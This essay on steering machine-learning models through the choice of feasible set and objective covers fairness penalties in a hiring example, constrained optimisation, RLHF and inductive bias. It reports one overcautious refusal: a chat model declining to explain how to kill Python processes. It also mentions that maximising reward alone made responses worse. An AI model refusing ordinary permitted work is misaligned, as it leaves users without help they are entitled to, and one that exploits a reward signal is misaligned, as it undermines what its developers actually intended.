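# Controlling a learned model through its feasible set and objective function, and the limits of that control

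## How a learning problem is set up, and where its designer can intervene

A machine-learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, such as a line through some points, a spam filter, or a chatbot. Two mathematical objects define what the algorithm searches for. The feasible set, written Θ (capital theta), contains every candidate model the algorithm may return. The objective function, f, scores each candidate, and training searches for one with a high score. People who want the model to behave in a certain way have traditionally narrowed Θ or changed f. How much control this gives them is disputed, and the question arises for simple statistical tools as well as for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

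Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, write the goal in a form that fits almost every branch of the field: find a solution θ that belongs to

arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

"Arg max" means the θ at which f is largest, not the largest value of f. Many textbooks instead minimise a loss, which is equivalent when the loss is −f.

### One formula, several kinds of learning

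Suppose an employer wants to predict a job applicant's aptitude, Y, from a number X that rates the résumé. A candidate model is a line, θ₁x + θ₂, so each solution is a pair of numbers and Θ is the set of all such pairs. The usual objective is the negative mean squared error,

f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²],

where θ(X) is the line's prediction and E stands for the average over everyone who might apply. A perfect predictor scores 0 and anything worse scores below that. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, Θ is a set of classifiers and f measures how often a classifier picks the right label.

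Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. At each step the thermostat is in a state (the room's temperature) and takes an action (heater on or off). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it is not. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with less weight on later rewards. The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three good steps in a row, starting at t = 0, give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because most environments involve chance, the objective is the expected return, which is the average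 over all the runs a policy might produce. Θ is then a set of policies, and f(θ) is the expected return of policy θ.

Developers of language models use a version of this in which the reward comes from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers. Annotators then mark the better of two responses to each of a range of prompts. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that accounts for those choices. The standard assumption is that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal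 and about 73% when y⁺ scores one point higher.

The language model then trains against those scores. Its objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ, treated as a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The expectation is over prompts and the responses that π_θ produces. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the new model, so it is zero when the two models agree and large when the new model often produces responses that the old one almost never did. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

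A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, scored 1 and 0, and the reference model produces each half the time. Shifting to 90% for the better response raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the KL divergence becomes about 0.37. The penalty for this shift is β times the divergence, which is 0.04 when β = 0.1, much less than the gain in reward, but 0.74 when β = 2, more than the gain.

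The KL term is a penalty, a part of the objective that discourages something without forbidding it. Chittepu and colleagues note that developers added it because maximising the reward alone tended to make the responses worse. In this setting, a run usually consists of one prompt and one complete response, so the reward and the return are the same. Lambert reports that the KL term was still the most common device of its kind in 2026. However, many developers of reasoning models, which train for longer and mostly on problems with checkable answers, have dropped it.

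### The true objective and its estimate

Nobody who trains a model knows f. The employer cannot average over everyone who might ever apply, and has only records of past applicants. The algorithm therefore works with an estimate. For the line it is the negative mean squared error over the m applicants on file:

f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

This is the empirical objective, and f is the true one. For any line chosen in advance, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of records grows. But training selects a line because its estimate is high, and an estimate can be high partly by luck, so the selected line's score on the training data tends to overstate its true value. Reinforcement learning has the same gap between the empirical and true objectives, since the designer sees a limited number of runs. Training from human feedback has it twice, because the reward model is trained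 on a finite set of comparisons and the language model is then trained on a finite set of prompts.

The data could also have come out differently, so *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019) treats the entire dataset D as a random variable and the algorithm as a function a, which makes the trained model, a(D), random too. Thomas and colleagues had already illustrated this with the résumé problem, using artificial data so that they knew the true distribution. They generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a line to every one. The best possible line in their setup is ⅔x, and the fitted lines scatter around it, with a spread in slope that works out at about 0.015. The spread is this small because the model has only two parameters, fitted to a thousand examples. Neural networks add randomness through their starting weights and the order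 in which they meet the examples, and the same notation covers this if the random seed is counted as part of D.

So before training, a careful statement about the result has to be a statement of the probability that a(D) will have some property.

### Parameters and behaviour

Training produces one specific θ, and its owner can read every number in it. For a line, this is nearly as good as knowing what the model does, because a slope of ⅔ immediately gives the prediction for any résumé.

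Neural networks are different, as Thomas and colleagues illustrate with one that controls a robot. Θ contains networks with the same structure but different weights, and each would make the robot move differently. A user may want to exclude from Θ every network that would injure someone, but typically cannot tell from the weights which ones would. The weights do determine the behaviour, and anyone can feed in an input and compute the output, but finding out whether a bad output ever occurs requires either trying every input or finding a shortcut through the arithmetic. Trying every input is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, because there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten.

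Designers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability. This field studies a network's inner workings to find shortcuts it has learned. Researchers have fully decoded some small networks. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes one trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like the hours on a clock). Researchers could decode it because they recognised Fourier structure, a pattern built from waves. For the largest current models, researchers have decoded only fragments.

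Language models may become useful for reading weights. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the most capable ones can already read the input layers of networks. An input layer is only the start of the computation, though, and *Weight Oracles* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a language model can describe what a whole network has learned from its weights. For now, developers mostly find out what a model does by running it, which leaves gaps. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

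### What the designer chooses

A designer can choose the feasible set Θ, the objective f, the data and the training algorithm. Designers have traditionally imposed requirements through Θ and f, by excluding unwanted solutions from Θ or adding a term to f that lowers their score. The data and the algorithm also affect which model training produces, although they look more like means to an end.

Changing the training data can change a model's behaviour even if the formula stays the same. In 2023, Anthropic's chat model Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to kill all Python processes on a server, saying that it should not recommend harming processes. Lambert says the accepted remedy for such refusals is to change the training data. He also warns against blaming training alone, because refusals are also affected by the instructions a company places before every conversation, which are outside the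 learning problem.

The influence of the training algorithm is easier to overlook. When a line is fitted using squared error, the objective has a single peak, which any competent algorithm reaches. A neural network's objective has many peaks. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the weights at each step, determines which kind of peak training reaches, as well as how fast. In one of their experiments, a small network learned three versions of a handwritten-digit task in succession, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They repeated the training with three optimisers (SGD, AdamW and Shampoo), from identical starting weights. The network trained with Shampoo retained the earlier tasks best, and its internal representation took up fewer dimensions. In another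 test, where a network learned the digits two at a time, forgetting was much sharper with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

These are toy networks, and Pascanu and colleagues describe the examples as closer to thought experiments. But their argument matters for Θ because, if an optimiser never reaches some of the networks in Θ, the set of models the designer can get is smaller than Θ.

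Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues that found a larger effect but made a less clean comparison. A model was given extra training on street directions phrased as "north" or "east", then tested on directions phrased as "left" and "right". Its per-step accuracy on that test was 80.8% before the extra training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of correct answers, lowered it to 1.3%. Designers seldom change only one part of a learning problem in practice, and these two methods differ in their objective, the source of their examples and their update rule, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

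### Inductive bias

Training examples almost never settle which model is right. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a case small enough to count, with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If the data give the correct output for 100 of the combinations, the other 28 are open, and 2²⁸ functions (about 268 million) fit the data perfectly. On any unseen combination, exactly half of these functions output yes, so the data alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing between yes and no.

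An algorithm's inductive bias is whatever breaks such ties. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980, in a phrase quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. Without such a bias, an algorithm can store examples but cannot generalize from them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes/no problems. A bias that helps on some problems must therefore hurt on others.

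The theorems give every problem equal weight, but nearly all of those problems are pure noise. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about are mostly simple, meaning that a short computer program can reproduce the data, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. When they reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for vision could learn from them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did untrained models with random weights. A single flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity may therefore work for many tasks. That bias is still an assumption about the world, and the philosophical paper *Solomonoff induction* (2026) maintains that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions.

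*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes biases that exclude solutions from biases that prefer some solutions over others. A designer can introduce either kind deliberately, but much bias arises without the designer choosing it. For instance, if a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has seen one example, with inputs (1, 1) and output 2, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, moves both weights by equal amounts here. It stops at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts from (3, 0). For a new input of (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5, although Θ, f and the data were the same in both runs.

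## The argument that this control is only indirect

A person can control a model's behaviour by narrowing Θ or changing f only if they know which narrowing or change will work. Thomas and colleagues based an argument on this point in 2017 and published a revised version in *Science* in 2019. They accept that some choice of Θ and f may rule out a given kind of undesirable behaviour, but argue that the person choosing usually cannot identify that choice without knowing the distribution behind the data or what each solution in Θ does. The control is indirect in the sense that this person can adjust Θ and f but cannot place a requirement on the trained model itself.

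Thomas and colleagues call the person who applies a learning algorithm the user, and the researcher who invented it the designer. A user might be a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, or a machine-learning researcher working on a self-driving car. A user might find a suitable feasible set Θ or objective function f through extra data analysis, but Thomas and colleagues think this is too much to ask of most users and hard even for experts.

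Their first example is the robot controlled by a neural network, whose user wants to exclude every harmful network from Θ but can't tell which ones are harmful. Subtracting a large penalty from f whenever the robot harms someone doesn't ensure safety either, because most reinforcement-learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best network from a finite amount of data. The algorithm may return a suboptimal network that hurts people. To be certain of the result, the user would have to understand the robot's future surroundings, how every network in Θ behaves, and how the algorithm works.

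The argument is almost obvious for a robot, because its network is so opaque. The hiring problem is a better test, because a line has two parameters and anyone can calculate what it does.

### The hiring example

As before, the employer wants a line that predicts aptitude, Y, from a résumé score, X. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Aptitude is normally distributed in each group, with mean 1 in group A, mean −1 in group B, and variance 1 in both. The résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 for every applicant. The employer does not know these distributions and has only the scores, aptitudes and groups of 1,000 past applicants. New résumés do not state the group.

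Thomas and colleagues measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' mean prediction errors:

d(θ) = E[θ(X) − Y | A] − E[θ(X) − Y | B].

In this example, members of group A have higher aptitude on average, so a line can give A higher predictions and still have d = 0. A negative d means the line underrates A relative to B. They offer this as one of many definitions of discrimination, and as an example of behaviour that users of standard algorithms cannot easily rule out.

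The most accurate line has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Across the whole pool, aptitude has mean 0 and variance 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the distance between the group means. The noise adds 1, so Var(X) = 3. Because the noise is unrelated to aptitude, Cov(X, Y) equals the variance of aptitude, which is 2. The slope is therefore 2/3 and the intercept is 0.

The average member of A has aptitude 1 and a résumé score of 1, and the line predicts 2/3, which is too low by 1/3. The average member of B has aptitude −1, and the line predicts −2/3, which is too high by 1/3. So d = −1/3 − 1/3 = −2/3. In the simulation of 10,000 training sets, the mean value of d was −0.67, which is a large gap given that most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

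This happens because the most accurate line shrinks every score by a third towards the pool's average, which is 0, since a high score usually reflects some lucky noise as well as ability. Although the algorithm never saw which group anyone belonged to, this pulls the scores of A's members towards a number below their group's average, and the scores of B's members towards a number above theirs.

### The usual suspects

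Thomas and colleagues rule out the familiar causes that an employer would probably suspect. The groups are equal in size, so group A is not underrepresented. The past aptitudes are accurate, so biased records did not cause the gap. A shortage of data did not cause it either, because with unlimited data the algorithm would return exactly 2x/3, and the gap would still be −2/3.

Perhaps a straight line is too crude. They reply that 2x/3 is the best predictor of any form, straight or curved, and this is slightly wrong. Their proof replaces the pool's distribution of aptitude with a single normal distribution, when it is a mixture of two. If an applicant with résumé score x belongs to A, the best prediction is (x + 1)/2, and if the applicant belongs to B it is (x − 1)/2. The odds of A against B are eˣ to 1. Weighting the two predictions by those odds gives

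x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. This curve has a mean squared error of about 0.662, against 0.667 for the line, and its gap is about −0.65. Their conclusion survives the correction, because even the ideal curve leaves nearly all of the gap in place.

Hiding the applicant's group from the algorithm did not prevent the gap. Revealing it would help, since the employer could fit a separate line to each group. With enough data, those lines would be (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2, which bring the gap to zero and lower the squared error to 0.5. Thomas and colleagues attach three conditions. First, the employer must know the group of every new applicant, which a résumé may not reveal. Second, there must be enough data, because small samples can produce a gap even on average. With five people per group, drawn from a different pair of distributions, the mean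 gap over 1,000 trials was 0.42. Third, the harm must be proportional to the error. Least squares brings the average error to zero, but the average harm can still differ between the groups if underrating someone by a point does more damage than overrating someone by a point does good.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, identify another drawback of using separate lines for the groups. Two applicants with the same résumé score receive predictions a full point apart if they belong to different groups, so equally able people are treated differently. The single line gives them the same prediction, but its predictions are wrong on average for each group.

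They also give a general formula for the gap. When the true relation between ability and outcome is linear and everyone's measurements are equally noisy, the gap in mean errors equals the noise's share of the variance in the scores, multiplied by the true slope and by the difference between the group means. Here the noise accounts for 1/3 of the variance, the true slope is 1 and the means differ by 2, so the gap is 2/3. On real data, adding noise or dropping features widened the differences between groups in predicted school grades and crime rates, but not in law students' grades, where the two groups had similar means and variances.

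Thomas and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to the objective, because minimising squared error conflicts with minimising the gap. In their example, the two conflict only because résumé scores measure aptitude imperfectly. If the scores measured it exactly, the line y = x would have no error and no gap. The employer never asked for a gap, which came from a correlation between accuracy and unfairness that is easy to miss even in a problem with two parameters.

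### How large a penalty?

Once the employer knows about the gap, the natural fix is to put it in the objective as a penalty, with a coefficient λ that sets its weight:

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|.

MSE is the mean squared error. Thomas and colleagues are right that choosing λ is harder than it looks, although their numbers need correcting.

A line through the origin with slope s has squared error 3s² − 4s + 2, and for slopes up to 1 its gap has size 2(1 − s). The intercept doesn't affect the gap, because it shifts both groups' errors equally, so the best intercept remains 0. Training therefore minimises

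3s² − 4s + 2 + 2λ(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = (2 + λ)/3. Substituting this slope gives a gap of size (2/3)(1 − λ) and a squared error of (2 + λ²)/3. These formulas hold up to λ = 1. From there on the slope stays at 1, with no gap and a squared error of 1.

λ must therefore be 0.85 to bring the gap down to 0.1. Thomas and colleagues report about 4.9, and one caption in the 2017 version gives 4.0. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because a thousand applicants are enough to estimate the slope quite precisely. Their plots may come from a penalty on the square of the gap, which would require λ = 4.25, although both versions print the absolute value.

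The table shows what happens with unlimited data if the employer gets λ wrong by a factor of two.

| λ | Slope | Size of gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.425 (half) | 0.808 | 0.383 | 0.727 |
| 0.85 (needed for a gap of 0.1) | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.908 |
| 1.7 (double) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Halving λ leaves a gap almost four times the target. Doubling it removes the gap entirely but makes the squared error about 10% larger than necessary. The two mistakes are far from equally serious, and an employer who cared mostly about fairness could set λ to 100 and get the same line as with 1.7. With this penalty, even a very large λ gives the most accurate of the lines that have no gap, although Thomas and colleagues warn that too large a λ will make the algorithm ignore accuracy altogether.

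But the employer cannot know in advance that 0.85 is the right number. If the variance of the résumé noise were 4 instead of 1, a λ of 0.85 would leave a gap of 1.05, and reaching 0.1 would take a λ of 3.7. The right value even depends on the units. If the employer rescored both résumés and aptitude on a scale ten times as fine, the same line would require a λ of 8.5. An employer can choose a tolerance for the gap, such as a tenth of a point of aptitude, by thinking about applicants, but choosing λ requires knowledge of the data.

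### Excluding the unfair lines

The employer could instead leave f alone and remove the unfair lines from Θ. Writing ε for the largest acceptable gap, the safe set is

S = {θ : |d(θ)| ≤ ε}.

In this example, with ε = 0.1, S contains every line with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05. Thomas and colleagues object that nobody can work out S without knowing the distribution of groups, aptitudes and résumé scores.

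For lines, this asks for more knowledge than the employer needs. Write Δx for the difference between the groups' mean résumé scores and Δy for the difference between their mean aptitudes. The gap of any line with slope s is then

d = sΔx − Δy.

S therefore depends on only two numbers from the distribution. An employer with good reason to think that résumé noise averages zero in both groups would not need even those. Δx and Δy would then be equal, so a slope of 1 would leave no gap, whatever the means, variances or shapes of the distributions. This employer could restrict Θ to lines of slope 1 and be confident of leaving no gap.

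The argument concerns missing knowledge and does not establish that control through Θ and f is impossible. A suitable Θ exists here and is simple to write down, and a suitable f exists with any λ from 0.85 up. Thomas and colleagues make the same point when they note that control engineers can keep a machine out of states they already know to be dangerous. How much the objection matters depends on the gap between what the user knows and what S requires. That gap is small for the line but very large for the robot, because nobody has a formula like sΔx − Δy that relates a network's weights to the injuries it will cause.

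Several algorithms, including one that Thomas helped develop in 2013, guarantee that the trained policy will belong to a safe set, but they work only if someone supplies that set first. Expert knowledge may not be enough to supply it. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the range of insulin settings that Thomas and colleagues assumed a doctor would propose still contained settings that often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

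Data can supply some of the missing knowledge, but it is more useful for finding a fault than for confirming a repair. Suppose the employer tests the ordinary line, 2x/3, on 1,000 fresh applicants. The standard error of the measured gap is about 0.05, so a true gap of −0.67 is easy to detect. If the employer instead tests a line with slope 1, whose true gap is zero, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the measured value. That is too wide to confirm that the gap is below 0.1, so the employer cannot show that the line is fair.

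### Treating fairness as a second objective

Multi-objective methods treat accuracy and fairness as separate objectives instead of combining them into a single score. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions for which any improvement on one objective makes another worse. In the hiring example, the frontier consists of the lines through the origin with slopes from 2/3 to 1. The four rows of the table are points on it.

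Thomas and colleagues object that someone must still pick a point on the frontier, which in their view amounts to picking λ. That seems too strong. If the frontier shows each line's gap in points of aptitude, the employer can choose the most accurate line with a gap of at most 0.1 without considering λ. Thomas and colleagues propose that the user specify a tolerance ε instead, on the ground that people understand its units, but a frontier plotted in the same units has the same advantage.

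A better objection is that the employer can only plot an estimated frontier, so the line at the point marked 0.1 may have a true gap of 0.2.

Thomas and colleagues also distinguish the purposes of the two approaches. A multi-objective method suits trade-offs like that of a patient with diabetes, who might reasonably accept slightly less steady blood sugar in exchange for injecting less insulin. But dangerously low blood sugar can kill, so they would aim to prevent any increase in it with high probability, whatever the gain elsewhere. They see no conflict in using both methods on the same problem.

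### Two different probabilities

"A 5% chance of undesirable behaviour" can mean two things, and Thomas and colleagues consider the difference central to their case.

Suppose a classifier labels tumours as benign or malignant and misses one malignant tumour in a thousand. That rate describes the model, and it depends only on the classifier's weights and the population of patients. Once the weights are fixed, the rate is the same whether or not anyone has measured it, and regardless of which training data happened to be sampled.

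It can also describe a learning algorithm, because a different training set D would have led to a different classifier, a(D). For example, the algorithm might return an unacceptable classifier, one that misses more than one malignant tumour in a thousand, for about 5% of training sets. The one-in-a-thousand limit applies to each classifier's errors across patients.

In the hiring problem, suppose the employer trains on 1,000 applicants with λ = 2, which is large enough that the trained line has a gap of exactly zero on those records. Because the records are a sample, the line's true gap is usually not zero. It varies across training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.063, so in roughly 11% of cases it is larger than 0.1 in one direction or the other. Each line has a fixed true gap, such as 0.12 for a slope of 1.06 or 0.02 for a slope of 1.01, so the 11% describes the training procedure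 rather than any particular line. Raising λ to 100 would not reduce the 11%, since the measured gap is already zero.

Thomas and colleagues reject a requirement of the form Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 95% for a fixed solution θ. A fixed solution either belongs to S or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1, and the requirement is equivalent to requiring that θ be in S.

It is also not enough to test each candidate separately and keep those that the data support with 95% confidence. Each unacceptable candidate may have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and an algorithm that searches through many candidates may well find one that did. If each test has an allowed error rate of δ, the probability of returning an unacceptable solution can be as high as δ times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 5%, this worst-case probability reaches 1 at twenty candidates.

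They therefore place the requirement on the algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here g measures how undesirable a solution's behaviour is, and a value of zero or below is acceptable. In the hiring problem, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε. The paper's remedy is a type of algorithm that meets this requirement, returning no model if necessary.

### Chance constraints

Operations researchers have worked with probabilistic requirements since the 1950s. A chance-constrained program looks for the best θ subject to

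Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where W stands for the uncertain circumstances in which someone will use θ. For the robot, W might be the surroundings it will face tomorrow, and the constraint would admit only networks that are unlikely to harm anyone there. This is a probability of the kind that describes a model. To work out which networks qualify, the user must know how likely each W is, and Thomas and colleagues object that users seldom do.

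They mention variants that need less knowledge, but say these tend to require convex problems and particular families of distributions, such as normal ones. A problem is convex when any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and every local optimum of the objective is global, and problems involving neural networks are not convex.

The reply is weakest against the scenario approach, which works directly from a sample. The user collects N independent observations of W, called scenarios, and, without needing to know the distribution, picks the solution with the lowest objective value among those acceptable in every scenario. For convex problems, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee "distribution-free", and the user need not assume that the uncertainty is normally distributed or even bounded. The main restriction was convexity,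 which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) still describes as crucial to deriving the standard guarantee.

Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, removed that restriction. Their bound depends on how many scenarios determine the solution. Suppose an employer draws a band around a line, making it as narrow as possible while still containing all 1,000 past applicants. Typically, three applicants at the edges determine the band, and removing the other 997 would not change it. With three determining applicants, the bound gives 95% confidence that the next applicant's chance of falling outside the band is at most about 1.1%. Scenario theory therefore already separates the two probabilities that Thomas and colleagues distinguish, here the 1.1% for the band and the 95% for the procedure that drew it, and it limits both without knowledge of the distribution.

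The theory still does not cover every intended case. One condition in Garatti and Campi is that adding a scenario the solution already handles must not change the solution. Ordinary neural network training violates this condition because almost any extra example changes the weights. The bound also becomes useless when nearly all the scenarios help determine the solution.

The hiring gap raises a different difficulty because the requirement concerns the difference between two group averages. No single applicant can satisfy or violate it, whereas each applicant falls either inside or outside a band. Thomas and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, no variant of chance-constrained programming could handle their example. The basic scenario method doesn't fit it directly either. For lines, the constraint |sΔx − Δy| ≤ ε is convex, so convexity isn't the obstacle.

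### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation replaces the single distribution with a set of possible environments and seeks a solution that works acceptably in all of them. Thomas and colleagues argue that most such methods perform poorly unless the user can specify a small set that very probably contains the real environment.

In the hiring example, suppose the employer knows that the groups' mean aptitudes differ by 2 and is sure that résumés are equally reliable for both groups. The mean scores then also differ by 2, and a slope of 1 leaves no gap. Now suppose the employer suspects that résumés may understate the difference by up to half a point, so Δx could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2. The line with the smallest worst-case gap then has a slope of about 1.14 and a gap of 0.29. If the tolerance is 0.1, this modest doubt about the résumés is enough to rule out every line in Θ.

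Risk-sensitive methods, a related family, change the objective to count the worst outcomes more heavily or penalise variation. They require less knowledge of the problem. But Thomas and colleagues point out that these methods target a fixed notion of risk, so a user who cares about some other behaviour, such as a gap between two groups, cannot simply specify it. They add that a robust method still needs a λ to weigh behaviour against accuracy. This is true if the behaviour is part of the objective, but if it is a constraint, the user only has to supply a tolerance.

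The user does not have to supply the set of environments either. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014), by Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, constructs the set from data using statistical hypothesis tests. In the hiring problem, the employer would use the past applicants to find a region that contains the true pair (Δx, Δy) with 95% confidence. Θ would then shrink to the lines whose gap is at most ε for every pair in the region, and training would pick the most accurate of them. If the region contains the true pair, every remaining line is acceptable, so it doesn't matter how many lines the algorithm compares. The probability of returning an unfair line is therefore at most 5%, which is the form of guarantee that Thomas and colleagues ask for.

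In their *Science* paper, they count data-driven robust optimisation among the existing examples of the algorithms they propose. They note that it had so far handled only convex constraints and certain forms of objective, which excluded the applications they tested.

The guarantee requires a large sample. With 1,000 applicants, the region is wide enough to add about 0.15 to the measured gap of any line with a slope near 1, so no line qualifies at a tolerance of 0.1 and the employer gets no model. With 10,000 applicants, the region adds only about 0.05, so lines with a measured gap below 0.05 qualify.

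## Penalties and explicit constraints in training

A designer who can measure an undesirable behaviour still has to build a requirement on it into training. A penalty with a fixed coefficient, like the λ in the hiring example, trades the behaviour off against performance. With an explicit constraint, the designer sets the acceptable level and the training algorithm searches for a weight that achieves it. Deep-learning developers often use penalties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

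They criticise one kind of penalty, the weighted sum. Written with a loss ℓ, it is

ℓ(θ) + λg(θ),

where g is the behaviour measure, acceptable at zero or below. Pushing g further below zero still lowers this sum, so training may sacrifice performance to exceed a requirement that the model already meets. A penalty of λ·max(0, g(θ)) charges only for violations. Ramirez and colleagues regard penalties on violations as a sound way to enforce a constraint and exempt them from the criticism.

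### When a fixed coefficient is enough

The weighted sum has a solid justification when ℓ and g are both convex, or bowl-shaped. Suppose θ* has the lowest loss of all acceptable solutions and lies exactly at the limit, where g = 0. Under mild conditions, there is then a number μ*, zero or above, for which

∇ℓ(θ*) + μ*∇g(θ*) = 0.

∇ stands for the slope in every direction, and μ* is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly.

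When λ = μ*, the equation means that the weighted sum is flat at θ*. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function reaches its minimum wherever it is flat, so θ* minimises the weighted sum. If ℓ is strictly convex, θ* is the only minimiser. In the hiring example, the coefficient of 0.85 that brought the gap down to 0.1 is the multiplier for that tolerance. But the result doesn't provide a way to find μ*, which usually requires solving the constrained problem.

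Penalties are also convenient because the designer minimises a single number and can use the same optimiser and code as for any other model. Some goals also have no natural threshold. A developer may prefer shorter answers but accept a longer one if it is more accurate, and a strict length limit would misrepresent that preference. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty is often the better choice in such cases.

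### A problem that no coefficient solves

Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable problem to show that the convex result can fail. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, x is about 0.524 and the loss is about 0.866.

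The weighted sum is cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative between the two ends, so its minimum must be at one end, and no coefficient λ can place it at arcsin ε. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the requirement fails. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the requirement but has the highest possible loss. If λ = 1, both ends are minima.

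Setting λ to the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.577, and the weighted sum is flat at the correct solution, x = 0.524, as in the convex case. But here the flat point is a maximum, so the correct solution is the worst available point under the weighted sum.

The reason is the shape of the trade-off curve. Plotting each x as the point (cos x, sin x) gives a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For a given λ, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin for as long as it still touches the curve. The quarter circle bulges away from the origin, so the last contact is always at an end. In a convex problem the curve bulges towards the origin, and the last contact can be at any point on it if the line has the right slope.

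In general, a weighted sum can reach only the points on the curve that a taut string stretched beneath it would touch. To find out whether the required level falls in a bulge, the designer would have to trace the curve around that level, which means solving the constrained problem.

A fixed penalty on violations does solve this example. With ε = 0.5 again, the objective to minimise is cos x + λ·max(0, sin x − 0.5). The penalty is zero up to x = arcsin 0.5 ≈ 0.524, so the total falls with cos x. From there to π/2, the total forms an arch that starts at 0.866 and ends at 0.5λ. If λ is above about 1.73, the arch ends higher than it starts, and the minimum is exactly at arcsin 0.5. The example is therefore a counterexample to weighted sums, but not to every penalty with a fixed coefficient.

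### Letting the weight adjust

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but changes the weight during training. The multiplier, μ, usually starts at zero. At each step the algorithm measures g for the current model and updates the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + ηg(θ)).

It then updates the model with the new multiplier:

θ ← θ − α[∇ℓ(θ) + μ∇g(θ)].

While the model violates the requirement, g is positive and the multiplier μ rises, so later updates put more weight on reducing g. Once the model more than meets the requirement, g is negative and μ falls, so updates put more weight on the loss again. The dual step size, η, sets how fast μ changes, and α is the ordinary learning rate. With η = 0, μ stays constant and the method reduces to a fixed penalty. If μ never stops growing, it is often a sign that no model can meet the requirement.

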